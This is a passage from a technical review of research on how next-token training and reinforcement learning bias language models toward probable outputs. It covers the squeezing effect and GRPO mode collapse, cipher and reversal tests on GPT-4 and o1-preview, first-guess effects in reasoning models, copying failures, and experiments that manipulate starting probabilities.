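The sum-to-one constraint also means that when training makes a response less probable, the lost probability must go to other outputs. Most of it goes to those that were already likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

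Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.80, an acceptable alternative 0.15 and a bad token 0.05. Training lowers the log-probability of the bad token. The bad token's logit falls, and the logit of each other token rises in proportion to its own current probability. With a step of size 1, the leading token's logit rises by 0.80 and the alternative's by only 0.15. The new probabilities are about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

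The bad token's probability fell by four percentage points, but the leading token's rose by ten. The other six points came from the acceptable alternative, which training had not penalized. *SPS* (2026) attributes this to the softmax's denominator, which grows as the leading token's score rises. The larger denominator lowers the probability of every token whose own score hasn't risen enough to offset it.

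Ren and Sutherland proved that, for a single prediction with a softmax output, punishing a label lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely remaining label. This squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the punished label was unlikely to begin with. They mainly wanted to explain why the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses can fall during DPO. Rejected responses written by other people or models may be improbable under the policy, and punishing them moves probability to the continuation the policy already makes most likely. They suggest that this may also be why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

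Reinforcement learning penalizes responses that the policy has just sampled, which are usually probable, though they still contain some unlikely tokens. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proved that in GRPO, when a token in a wrong rollout has a negative advantage, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their probabilities. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same formula to argue that valid but improbable branches of reasoning gain almost nothing when training penalizes an error.

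*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) points out that the effect of punishing a token depends heavily on which token it is. If the token with a probability of 0.80 is wrong, punishing it with the same step size flattens the distribution, lowering its probability to 0.74 and raising the other two to about 0.20 and 0.06. This case matters most when a common answer is wrong, and here negative feedback works against the preference for probable text. Squeezing strengthens the preference mainly when training punishes rare mistakes and leaves a dominant token in place.

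GRPO also limits squeezing in a way that the single-token formula doesn't show. The advantages in a group add up to zero, as they did in the multiplication example. At the first position of the response, which all the rollouts share, the punishments therefore raise the logits of unsampled tokens by exactly as much as the reward lowers them. This holds before clipping, provided every rollout has equal weight. The effects no longer cancel once the rollouts diverge. If only a wrong rollout reaches some point in the reasoning, no reward offsets the punishment there, and the full squeezing effect applies.

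### Disagreement over the cause

A KL penalty gives the objective a single best policy, though training may not find it. Lochab and colleagues proved that without the penalty, any policy that always answers correctly achieves the maximum. A policy that always gives the same correct solution therefore scores as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over all correct solutions. A vanishingly small penalty would single out the policy that keeps the reference model's odds among correct solutions. With no penalty, the final policy depends on the course training takes.

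In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute the collapse to the objective itself. They study the three-answer kind of problem in continuous time with exact gradients. The log-odds between two outcomes then change at a rate equal to the difference in their probability × advantage. If both are correct, the more probable one gains probability relative to the other, which makes its next update larger still. They conclude that any policy that maximises average reward will collapse, whatever the optimisation algorithm.

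Their equation is right for ordinary gradient ascent on softmax logits, but their conclusion is broader than the equation supports. The natural gradient maximises the same average reward and keeps the odds fixed. With a KL penalty, the odds settle at finite values if training optimises the penalised objective exactly. The argument for exponentially growing odds also assumes that the difference between the updates doesn't shrink. When all the correct answers earn the same reward, their advantages approach zero as the model stops making mistakes. In the three-answer example, the odds of A to B then grow only roughly as the square root of training time.

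He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, reached nearly the opposite view of the objective. Under GRPO's clipping rule, once a correct response's probability has risen by a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, any further increase adds nothing to the objective. Raising a response from 0.001 to 0.0012 therefore adds as much as raising one from 0.5 to 0.6, and takes far less probability from other responses. If training reached the maximum of this clipped objective, the probabilities of rare and common correct samples should rise by about the same factor.

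In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs, using 32 attempts per theorem. For 800 of the training problems, they ranked each problem's attempts by their probability before training. In practice, training usually raised the probability of the correct proofs that had been most likely, but almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs. They concluded that the loss favours neither likely nor unlikely proofs, and that the bias towards likely ones probably comes from the optimiser.

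Some evidence for this comes from changing the number of updates made on each batch of rollouts. Implementations usually make one, so clipping has little chance to act. With two or three, common proofs reach the clipping limit first, and later updates concentrate on rare ones. He et al. found that the extra updates improved the model's chance of solving a theorem within many attempts. They raised the KL coefficient from 0.02 to 0.10 at the same time, but report that the higher coefficient alone produced little improvement.

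The disagreement is partly about what counts as a response. He et al. consider individual proofs, and a long proof rarely appears twice in the same group. Sinha et al. consider outcomes, which many different rollouts can share. If 20 rollouts use a common method and one uses a rare method, a loss that weights each rollout equally still reinforces the common method 20 times as much.

Lochab and colleagues combine the two explanations. The objective doesn't determine how to divide probability among correct solutions, so the division depends on which solutions are sampled. In their simulation of a small policy with three correct outputs and no KL penalty, the output that started with the highest probability came to dominate. When all three started equally probable, one happened to be sampled a few more times in an early batch, and training amplified that lead until it dominated.

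The second result shows that collapse and a preference for probable text are separate phenomena. When the policy starts from a uniform distribution, the response it collapses onto is arbitrary. A language model doesn't start from a uniform distribution, so it will more often collapse onto the response that next-token training made likely. But random sampling can occasionally favour another response, and the final policy may then concentrate on text that was less probable under the base model.

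GX-Chen and colleagues found signs of both effects when they asked a 3-billion-parameter language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave the same reward for either number in the correct format. The KL optimum would have kept the base model's odds. Yet all but one of the ordinary training runs, with penalties from 0.001 to 0.03, ended up producing only one number. Most of these settled on 1, which the base model had preferred. The optimum explains why training didn't correct the preference for 1, but not why almost every run eliminated the other number. Weak penalties, noisy samples and the gradient's bias towards probable responses are possible reasons, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

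These disputes concern correct answers that earn equal rewards. *Consistency Is Not Always Correct* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses a case where the common method is better on average. It models reasoning as a path through a tree of steps, some of which are very unlikely under the base model. It proves that several algorithms, including GRPO without a KL penalty, eventually push the probability of every path containing such a step towards zero. The model then fails on any problem that only such a path can solve. Keeping a KL penalty or leaving out easy problems helps preserve these paths.

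The proof uses exact average gradients, so its result doesn't depend on unlucky sampling. It assumes that a path's chance of being correct is proportional to its probability among the valid paths, and that the model chooses a path knowing only the type of question, not the particular problem. Under these assumptions, always using the common path earns the most reward, just as always answering "30" does for the model that can't count the letters. Bu and colleagues warn against applying the theorem directly to large models. A model that could recognise the unusual problems would earn more by using the rare path on them.

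## Tests of finished models on tasks where probability should not matter

A fixed rule can decode a simple cipher or reverse a list of words, and it works as well on strange sentences as on ordinary ones. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues used such tasks to look for the errors that the Bayesian argument predicts.

They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks. Six required rearranging or re-encoding text: shift ciphers such as rot-13, a cipher based on the keyboard layout, Pig Latin, reversing the order of words, swapping each article with the word before it, and forming acronyms. The other five were counting, sorting, multiplication, applying a linear function and recalling the birthdays of public figures. The team chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes. Most prompts asked for the answer without written reasoning, and the temperature was zero.

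### Common and uncommon answers

For several of the tasks, the team prepared three sets of sentences. The high-probability set contained 100 sentences from the news service Global Voices, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the medium-probability set, a language model replaced some of the words with grammatical but unlikely ones, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Each replacement was as long as the original word, so that length would not make the improbable sentences harder. For the low-probability set, the team shuffled all but the first and last words of the medium-probability sentences, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" For the cipher test, the team used the older model GPT-2 to check that the three sets of ciphertext were about equally probable as inputs.

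GPT-4 did worse on improbable answers in all of these tests. The improbable answers in the table are shuffled sentences, except in the acronym test, where they are rare words.

| Task | GPT-4, probable answer | GPT-4, improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Converting Pig Latin to English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
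| Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |

The reversal result is the most telling of these. Someone who can reverse one list of words can reverse any other list of the same length, whatever the words mean. GPT-4 reversed nearly every list that became an ordinary sentence when reversed, but failed on almost half of those that became a jumble. Accuracy rose with output probability across the three sets, and familiarity with individual words can't explain the whole gap, because the shuffled sentences contain exactly the same words as the medium-probability ones.

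The article-swapping result is harder to interpret because swapping a few articles leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so an improbable output nearly always comes from an improbable input. McCoy and colleagues ran extra experiments and concluded that output probability was the likely cause, but they couldn't completely separate its effect from that of input probability.

In another cipher test, the team predicted which wrong answers the models would give. They changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similarly spelled word that made little sense there, and encoded the sentence in rot-13. One sentence became "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word, "bjy", as "own", which would have been "bja" in rot-13. It also turned "otters" into "others" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". Both models produced the more probable word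 more often than the correct one.

A preference for probable text would produce these errors, but so would a habit of correcting typing mistakes. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that such corrections are sometimes desirable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through post-training, which could have encouraged them to correct what looked like a user's mistake. The habit could also come from next-token training, so the two explanations could both be true.

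GPT-4's wrong answers were less like the correct ones when the cipher was unfamiliar. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. For wrong answers, it averaged 3.4 with rot-13 and 68.4 with the much rarer rot-10. Some of the rot-10 answers were famous quotations unrelated to the message, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the Bayesian account of a poorly learned cipher.

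Frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain every error, however. When GPT-4 decoded rot-2, it wrote "decryption" in place of "decision", which is a much more common word, and it turned a sentence about a city council into one about a code breaker. The model was still favouring probable continuations, but these were probable because the instructions in the prompt mentioned ciphers and decoding.

The team also asked the models to count the words or characters in lists of 1 to 100, and compared accuracy with how often each number appears in C4, a large collection of web text. Small numbers are more common and easier to count to, so the team also compared some numbers with their neighbours, choosing numbers at least twice as frequent as each of the two above and the two below. The models were much more accurate on these numbers than on their neighbours, although the average number was the same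 in both groups. Across the full range, GPT-4's accuracy at counting words had a rank correlation of 0.84 with a number's frequency and 0.70 with its size.

Even here, frequency may not be the whole explanation. Many of the common numbers are round, and people often give estimates as round numbers. A model that can only estimate a list's length might answer "30" for that reason. It could have learned this convention from next-token training too, but the convention applies to uncertain quantities and would not necessarily extend to ciphers or word lists.

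### Common and rare versions of the same task

The same study also compared familiar tasks with rarer ones that seemed no more complicated. Of the 25 possible shift ciphers, GPT-4 was at least 50 per cent accurate on the three most common, with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3 per cent on all the others. A person who could decode messages with shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with a shift of 2, but GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on a shift of 1, 76 per cent on a shift of 3 and 2 per cent on a shift of 2.

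Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting English to Pig Latin | The same, with "uv" as the ending instead of "ay" | 39% | 13% |
| Joining the first letters of words | Joining the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 | Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sorting alphabetically | Sorting in reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |

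The common arithmetic function is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. To rule out an effect of its answers being more familiar numbers, the team repeated the test with inputs chosen so that both functions had the same answers. GPT-4 scored 44 per cent on the conversion and still got nothing right on the other function.

In Pig Latin, the first consonants of a word move to the end and "ay" follows. Speakers differ only in the ending (such as "way", "ay", "yay" or "hay") that they add to words beginning with a vowel, so most words are the same in every variant. GPT-4's accuracy at writing Pig Latin still ranged from 42 per cent for the most common variant to 23 per cent for a rare one. Its accuracy at decoding Pig Latin didn't vary significantly between variants. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending may be easier than producing one.

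Whether two tasks are equally difficult is partly a matter of judgement. A language model reads tokens, not letters, and may identify the first letter of a word more easily than the second. The team checked that both models could spell single-token words almost perfectly, but the words in the acronym test were two tokens long. The sorting test had a better control, which used numbers instead of words. In C4, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, whereas descending numerical order comes up only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82 per cent accuracy in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, so sorting backwards wasn't difficult in itself.

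The frequencies are estimates, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data. In C4, rot-13 is by far the most common shift cipher, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents from C4. Rot-13 appears mainly in online forums, while explanations of ciphers tend to use the smaller shifts.

As the team had expected, rare inputs usually reduced accuracy much less than rare outputs did. The exception was recalling birthdays, which GPT-4 got right for 99 per cent of the most frequently mentioned people and 23 per cent of the least mentioned. That result is evidence of missing knowledge, but little evidence either way about a preference for common answers.

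### Reinforcement learning and o1

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, the first public version of OpenAI's o1. They left out the tasks with the most examples because each answer was fairly expensive. They tested the effect of output probability on four tasks: decoding rot-13, Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal. On all four, o1-preview was more accurate when the correct answer was probable text. On rot-13, its accuracy was 92 per cent for the most probable sentences and 47 per cent for the least probable.

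Those scores are far better than GPT-4's 51 and 13 per cent, but the gap between probable and improbable answers grew from 38 percentage points to 45. Percentage points can mislead when scores approach 100, but the gap also grew when measured by odds. GPT-4's odds of decoding a sentence correctly were about 7 times higher for the most probable sentences than for the least probable, and o1-preview's were about 13 times higher. So o1-preview was no less sensitive to probability than GPT-4, at least on this task. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because o1-preview reasoned before answering and ran at its default settings, while GPT-4 answered directly at a temperature of zero.

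On the original tests, however, o1-preview did about as well on the rare version of each task as on the common one. Its accuracy at forming acronyms was 100 per cent from first letters and 99.9 per cent from second letters, compared with 76 and 3 per cent for GPT-4.

Scores that high can hide a difference through a ceiling effect, in which a model gets nearly everything right on both versions of a task even though one is slightly harder. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tests harder. In the new sorting test, every word began with the letter "i", so o1-preview had to compare at least the second letters. It did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. In the new cipher test, they compared a shift of 13 with the much rarer shift of 12 and varied the probability of the answers. Accuracy was similar for the two shifts when the answers were probable,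 but o1-preview did worse on the rare shift when the answers had medium or low probability.

So o1-preview seemed to do as well on rare tasks as on common ones partly because the questions were easy. It was still an improvement on GPT-4, which had failed almost completely at some of the rare tasks that o1-preview handled well. But the gap on harder tests shows that equal scores on an easy test are poor evidence that a model is no longer sensitive to probability.

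A test can also be too hard for accuracy to show the effect of probability. When GPT-3.5 encoded sentences in rot-13, it came closer to the correct answer on ordinary sentences than on shuffled ones, with edit distances of about 24 and 39 characters. Accuracy did not show this advantage, because the model got only 2 per cent of ordinary sentences and 5 per cent of shuffled ones entirely right.

The number of tokens in o1-preview's hidden reasoning served a similar purpose. On all four tasks, the model used more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for second-letter than for first-letter acronyms, and more for the rare cipher than for the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same within each pair. In each of the other three pairs of tasks, it used almost the same number of tokens for both.

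Longer reasoning suggests that a task was harder for the model, but not necessarily because the task was rare. To find the second letter of each word, a model may write the word out letter by letter, which it may not need to do to find the first. The extra tokens would then reflect the steps required, but the team couldn't check this because o1's chains of thought were hidden.

### Written reasoning and first guesses

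*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) found that probability also affected models that write out their reasoning. When a model decodes a cipher one letter at a time, each step is a simple lookup, so the probability of the whole sentence should hardly matter. But the model produces each step by predicting tokens, and it still has to assemble the letters into words. It can therefore write "own" after correctly working out "o", "w" and "l". The 2024 study of o1 cites this result as one reason to expect the same effect in hidden reasoning.

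A model may also have a likely answer before it starts reasoning, and this may affect its reasoning. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, found evidence of this effect in the open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and the smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. To find a model's first guess, they inserted the end-of-reasoning marker before it had done any reasoning, which forced it to answer at once. They repeated this 64 times for each question and measured how far the guesses were from the answer the model gave after reasoning normally.

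The guesses were often wrong. On questions in Chinese about the number of letters in a word, DeepSeek-R1's most frequent guess was correct 56 per cent of the time, and its answer after reasoning 99 per cent of the time. On AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the figures were 3 and 77 per cent. Reasoning therefore corrected most of the wrong first guesses.

The guess still affected how long the models reasoned. Dang and colleagues split the questions in each test in half by how far the first guesses were from the final answer. Across the three models and three of the tests, reasoning was 21 to 43 per cent longer in the half with the larger differences. The models took about the same number of tokens to reach an answer for the first time, whatever the quality of the guess. The extra tokens came afterwards, when the models went back over work they had already finished. This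 suggests that the longer reasoning was not simply a result of harder questions also producing worse guesses.

To test the cause, the team let R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reason until it first reached an answer, then deleted the question from its context and let it continue. On AIME 2024, the model normally reached its first answer after about 5,000 tokens and continued to about 10,800. Without the question, it stopped at about 7,700, which cut the reasoning after the first answer by 54 per cent. Accuracy didn't fall. On the other tests, the reduction was 31 to 36 per cent.

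Deleting the question removes the source of the first guess, but it also prevents the model from comparing its work with the question, which is an ordinary reason to keep checking. In a more direct test of the first guess's effect, they trained the model to have particular first guesses, some right and some wrong, and found that wrong guesses led to more redundant reasoning and right ones to less.

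This could explain why o1-preview used more tokens when the correct answer was improbable. If its first guess tended to be a common answer, an uncommon result would conflict with that guess more often and lead to more checking. But Dang and colleagues didn't measure how common the guesses were in ordinary text. In one example, a model guessed about 20 for a mathematics problem whose answer was 211. That guess may have come from a rough estimate based on the question's details rather than from a preference for common numbers. A direct test would use questions of equal difficulty and vary how common their answers are.

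Their causal experiments also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by fine-tuning an existing model on text that R1 generated, and did not use reinforcement learning on it. The model may have copied a habit that R1 got from reinforcement learning, or may have the habit for some other reason.

### How well the findings have aged

GPT-4 and o1-preview are old models by 2026 standards, and many reported weaknesses of language models haven't lasted. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the original tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect, and classified the finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They found that 44 per cent of the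 findings had expired, 34 per cent had weakened, 16 per cent had persisted and 6 per cent had become stronger.

The findings that no longer hold include failures to count letters and to do arithmetic in bases other than ten. Arithmetic in an unusual base is a rare version of a very common task, so the improvement there is consistent with o1-preview's improvement on second-letter acronyms and unfamiliar ciphers. On tasks about as hard as the ones GPT-4 failed, the best models probably no longer do much worse on rare versions than on common ones.

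The sensitivity to output probability may not have faded as much. In o1-preview, it remained strong on ciphers even as the gap between common and rare tasks nearly closed. A model that rarely miscounts letters could still favour common numbers when it does. To test this, researchers would have to use strings long enough to cause errors and check whether those errors lean towards common answers. The harder sorting test is a reason not to infer too much from high scores on the original questions.

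One of the three findings that became stronger is that models asked for a random number choose some numbers much more often than others. Queen and Zou found a stronger skew in newer models than the original study reported. This skew resembles the collapse onto one number that GX-Chen and colleagues produced by training a small model to choose between 1 and 2. It isn't probability sensitivity, because a request for a random number has no single right answer. The skew needn't match how often each number appears in text, but it suggests that a model can become more accurate on questions with one right answer while giving less varied answers to questions with many.

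### When a failure has another cause

The best models still fail at some simple tasks, but for reasons that may have little to do with how common the text is. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings exactly. Some strings contained only two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and were between about a hundred and about four thousand symbols long. Others were lists of 200 to 500 measurements from simulated physics experiments, which the models had to turn into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial fraction of the strings. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50 per cent.

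Wen and colleagues attribute models' failures at copying arbitrary strings to positional encoding, the part of the network's design that represents where each token stands in the text. The failures may therefore not reflect a preference for probable text, although copying seems like an ideal test of one because the rule is trivial and the correct output is often meaningless. A model could copy a string by tracking its position and retrieving the symbol at the same position in the original. It could also search the original for the last few symbols it has written and copy whatever comes next. The second method is easier with the usual encoding, but it fails when the same sequence occurs in several places.

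To test this, the team built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then flipping some of the symbols at random. The more of the repetition they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. A repetitive string is easier to predict one token at a time, so a simple preference for probable text should make copying more accurate. The preference could still contribute to the errors, because a model may continue the repeating pattern where it should copy a flipped symbol.

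The stronger evidence comes from changing the encoding. Wen and colleagues designed one that treats each line of text as a row in a grid, so that a symbol and its copy share a column. They trained small networks from scratch on strings of up to 100 symbols. Twelve-layer networks with the new encoding could copy strings a hundred times as long without error, while those with the standard encodings did far worse. Fine-tuning an existing 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on copying didn't fix the problem. The small networks did the same task and differed only in their encoding, so the next-token objective can't explain why some succeeded and others failed.

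That explanation fits the results of the 2023 study less well. A shuffled sentence has the same words as the original and usually no more repeated phrases, yet GPT-4 did worse on it. Nor does the explanation account for GPT-4 writing "own" for "owl". The copying study shows that a model can fail a trivial task for reasons other than next-token training, so a failure is evidence of that training's influence only if it is more frequent when the answer is improbable and everything else stays the same.

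Poor knowledge of the keyboard layout was a further cause of error, and it explains much of GPT-4's difficulty with the keyboard cipher. This cipher replaces each letter with the one to its right on the keyboard, and GPT-4 never got a whole sentence right. When McCoy and colleagues included a table of which letter became which, accuracy rose to 12 per cent and the typical number of wrong characters fell from 18 to 4.

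Small changes in wording also had large effects. GPT-4 did better at the Celsius calculation when the prompt mentioned temperature, and also when the team added a sentence with no useful information. Accuracy on a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to a model's ability. The gaps between probable and improbable answers are more reliable, because both kinds of question used the same prompt.

These tests can't show which stage of training caused the gap. GPT-4 had already gone through RLHF when McCoy and colleagues tested it, and OpenAI hasn't released the base model behind either GPT-4 or o1. Reinforcement learning could have weakened o1's sensitivity to output probability or strengthened it, and the finished model's scores are compatible with both. Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4 doesn't settle the matter, because the two may differ in their training text, size and fine-tuning as well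 as in reinforcement learning. To separate these causes, researchers need a model whose probabilities before reinforcement learning they know or can set.

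## Training experiments that set the starting probability on purpose

Some researchers have changed how likely a model is to give a particular response, then applied reinforcement learning and measured how much the starting probability mattered. Clay and colleagues did this with four open Qwen models, using the film line that begins "life is like a box of chocolates".

The experiment used three versions of each model: the original, a "raised" version and a "suppressed" version. The raised version was fine-tuned on a mixture of film lines in which the target line appeared 20 per cent of the time. The suppressed version was trained with the usual objective reversed, which increased the loss on the target line until the model almost never produced it. During reinforcement learning, a response received a reward of 0 unless it contained the exact target line. If it did, the reward was between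 0.5 and 1, depending on how much other text the response contained.

The table shows how often each version produced the line in 10,000 samples, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Original | Raised | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
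| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The comparisons within a row are the most useful because the model and the reward are the same. Qwen2-1.5B learned the line almost perfectly from a starting probability of 8 per cent, but hardly at all from 0.3 per cent. Size didn't make up for a low starting probability. Qwen3-8B was the largest of the four models, but its original version never produced the line, so it never earned a reward.

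*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposed that pretraining prepares a model for later training mainly by giving good responses a non-negligible probability, or coverage. Clay and colleagues present their results as evidence for this principle. The results support it but don't establish a fixed threshold for the starting probability. Clay and colleagues describe the original Qwen3-1.7B as having failed entirely, although its probability of producing the line rose about twentyfold. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps before it learned the line, so a longer run might have helped the smaller model too. A result of 0.00 per cent in 10,000 samples is also consistent with a true probability of up to about 0.03 per cent, which might be enough for a much larger training run to work.

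### Partial credit for steps

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mathematics problem from AIME 2025. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines, one with 67 solutions and the other with 51. Both lines include (0, 0), which is counted only once, so the answer is 117 rather than 118.

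Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.92 per cent of 128 samples before reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and in 10.2 per cent afterwards, an increase from 5 correct samples to 13. For a version that the team had first fine-tuned on the correct solution, the rate rose from 26.6 to 85.9 per cent.

Qwen2-7B had learned the film line almost perfectly from a similar start of 3.52 per cent, so the starting probability of a complete success doesn't determine the outcome alone. One possible reason is that every successful rollout in the film task contains the same few words, while correct solutions to the mathematics problem can differ in nearly every sentence, so each reward there also reinforces a lot of incidental text. The two experiments also used different models, so this explanation is only a guess.

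The team then gave partial credit. A second language model, with 32 billion parameters, checked each rollout for five steps, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the solution that the lines share. The steps were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The correct answer earned 1, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. Under this reward, the original model's success rate rose from 3.92 to 92.2 per cent. Some of its solutions used valid methods other than the one the team had used for fine-tuning.

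Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that it had almost no chance of producing. Another interpretation is that partial credit divides an improbable behaviour into fairly probable steps. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the model has an even chance of getting each one right if the previous ones are right. It completes the solution in about 3 per cent of attempts. A pass-or-fail reward reinforces only those attempts, but partial credit reinforces the half that get the first step right, then those that get further. If the chance of success at each step rises to 90 per cent, the model completes the solution in 59 per cent of attempts.

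Now suppose that four of the steps are certain and the other has a 3 per cent chance. The complete solution is just as improbable at the start, but partial credit helps little, because nearly every rollout earns the same credit for the easy steps. On this view, partial credit helps most when no single step is very rare.

The suppressed model fits this interpretation. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it still never gave the right answer. The five steps are worth 0.6 in total, and so is an answer of 118. The model therefore seems to have learned to earn nearly all the credit available without giving the answer that fine-tuning had suppressed.

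The film task gave similar results when the team replaced the pass-or-fail reward with one based on edit distance, which gave more credit to responses closer to the target. Qwen3-1.7B then reached 48.8 per cent instead of 10.0, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0 per cent instead of 0.71. But the original Qwen3-8B still never produced the line, and every version that started at 0.00 per cent in either task finished at 0.00 per cent, with or without partial credit. Partial credit can therefore overcome a low starting probability, but these experiments give no evidence that it can overcome one close to zero.

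Partial credit also has drawbacks. The film line has 68 characters, so a response with one wrong letter loses only about 1.5 per cent of the edit-distance reward. The raised Qwen3-1.7B learned the exact line less well under this reward than under the pass-or-fail one. For the mathematics problem, the team had to know the solution, list its parts, anticipate a common mistake and penalise rollouts that repeated early steps to collect credit. This is possible for one problem with a known solution, but much harder for thousands of problems or for a problem that nobody has solved. In these experiments, the reward provided information about the solution that a pass-or-fail checker would not have provided.

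### When the rare response works better

Reinforcement learning can also reverse a base model's preference without partial credit if the rare kind of response succeeds more often than the common kind. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) studied this with parity, a problem in which the model receives a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to give their product. Neural networks have great difficulty learning to do this in one step, but learn it easily if they can write down the running product as they go.

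The team trained small networks from scratch on lists of 50 numbers. In one experiment, a quarter of the training examples showed the running product and the rest gave only the answer. After next-token training, networks sampled at a temperature of 1 wrote the running product a quarter of the time, as in the training data, and those answers were right. Otherwise they guessed and were right half the time, which made their overall accuracy 62.5 per cent. Under greedy decoding, they always gave only the answer, so they did no better than guessing.

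Greedy decoding fails whenever the long examples make up less than a third of the training data. Call their share p. A long answer always begins by copying the first number in the list, and a short answer matches that number half the time by chance. After a first token that matches, the probability that the answer continues is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ 2) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

The probability of continuing after the first number is above one half only if p is above one third. When p is 0.25, that probability is 0.4, so greedy decoding stops after one number.

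Reinforcement learning raised the networks' greedy accuracy from about 50 to 100 per cent within a few rounds. The simplest algorithm the team analysed keeps the correct responses and trains the model to predict them. All the long answers are correct, but only half of the short ones are, so the odds of a long answer double each round. If long answers start as 25 per cent of responses, they make up 40 per cent after one round and 57 per cent after two. Even if they started as one in a million, they would exceed one third after 19 rounds.

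The main obstacle is therefore finding a long answer to reinforce, rather than running enough rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that this process learns parity efficiently unless the share of long examples shrinks exponentially as the list gets longer. If that share were one in 2⁵⁰ for a list of 50 numbers, the model would have to generate about a million billion responses to produce one long one.

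The speed also depends on how much better the rare response is. If the short answers were right 90 per cent of the time, the odds of a long answer would rise by only 11 per cent per round, and long answers would take 59 rounds instead of 9 to go from one in a thousand responses to one in three. If both kinds were always right, the odds wouldn't change, because reinforcement learning corrects a preference for the common response only to the extent that the preference lowers reward.

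In a more realistic test, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model, on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, with full solutions for only 5 per cent of them. Reinforcement learning quickly brought the model's accuracy up to that of a model fine-tuned entirely on full solutions. In the parity experiments, however, starting reinforcement learning too early in next-token training sometimes produced longer answers that were still wrong. The model has to learn from the rare examples how to carry out the method, not just how to write answers of the same length.

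The rare response in these experiments is a method that works on every question, so when it succeeds on one question, the model becomes more likely to use it on the next. McCoy and colleagues tested rare answers that are each correct for only one question, such as an improbable sentence in a cipher. A model can't learn to favour one such sentence for all ciphertexts, though it can learn to decode carefully in general.

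Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, examined a case in which several methods compete. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text that included up to three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contained solutions written as code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contained solutions in ordinary language. Each set had a recognisable format, so the team could tell which one a response resembled. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, mostly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO.

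Almost every run settled on one format, usually within one pass through the problems. This was usually the format in which the model had been most accurate at the start, but not always the most common one. In one run, 62 per cent of a small model's responses initially followed the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent followed the more accurate TinyGSM format, but reinforcement learning made TinyGSM dominant.

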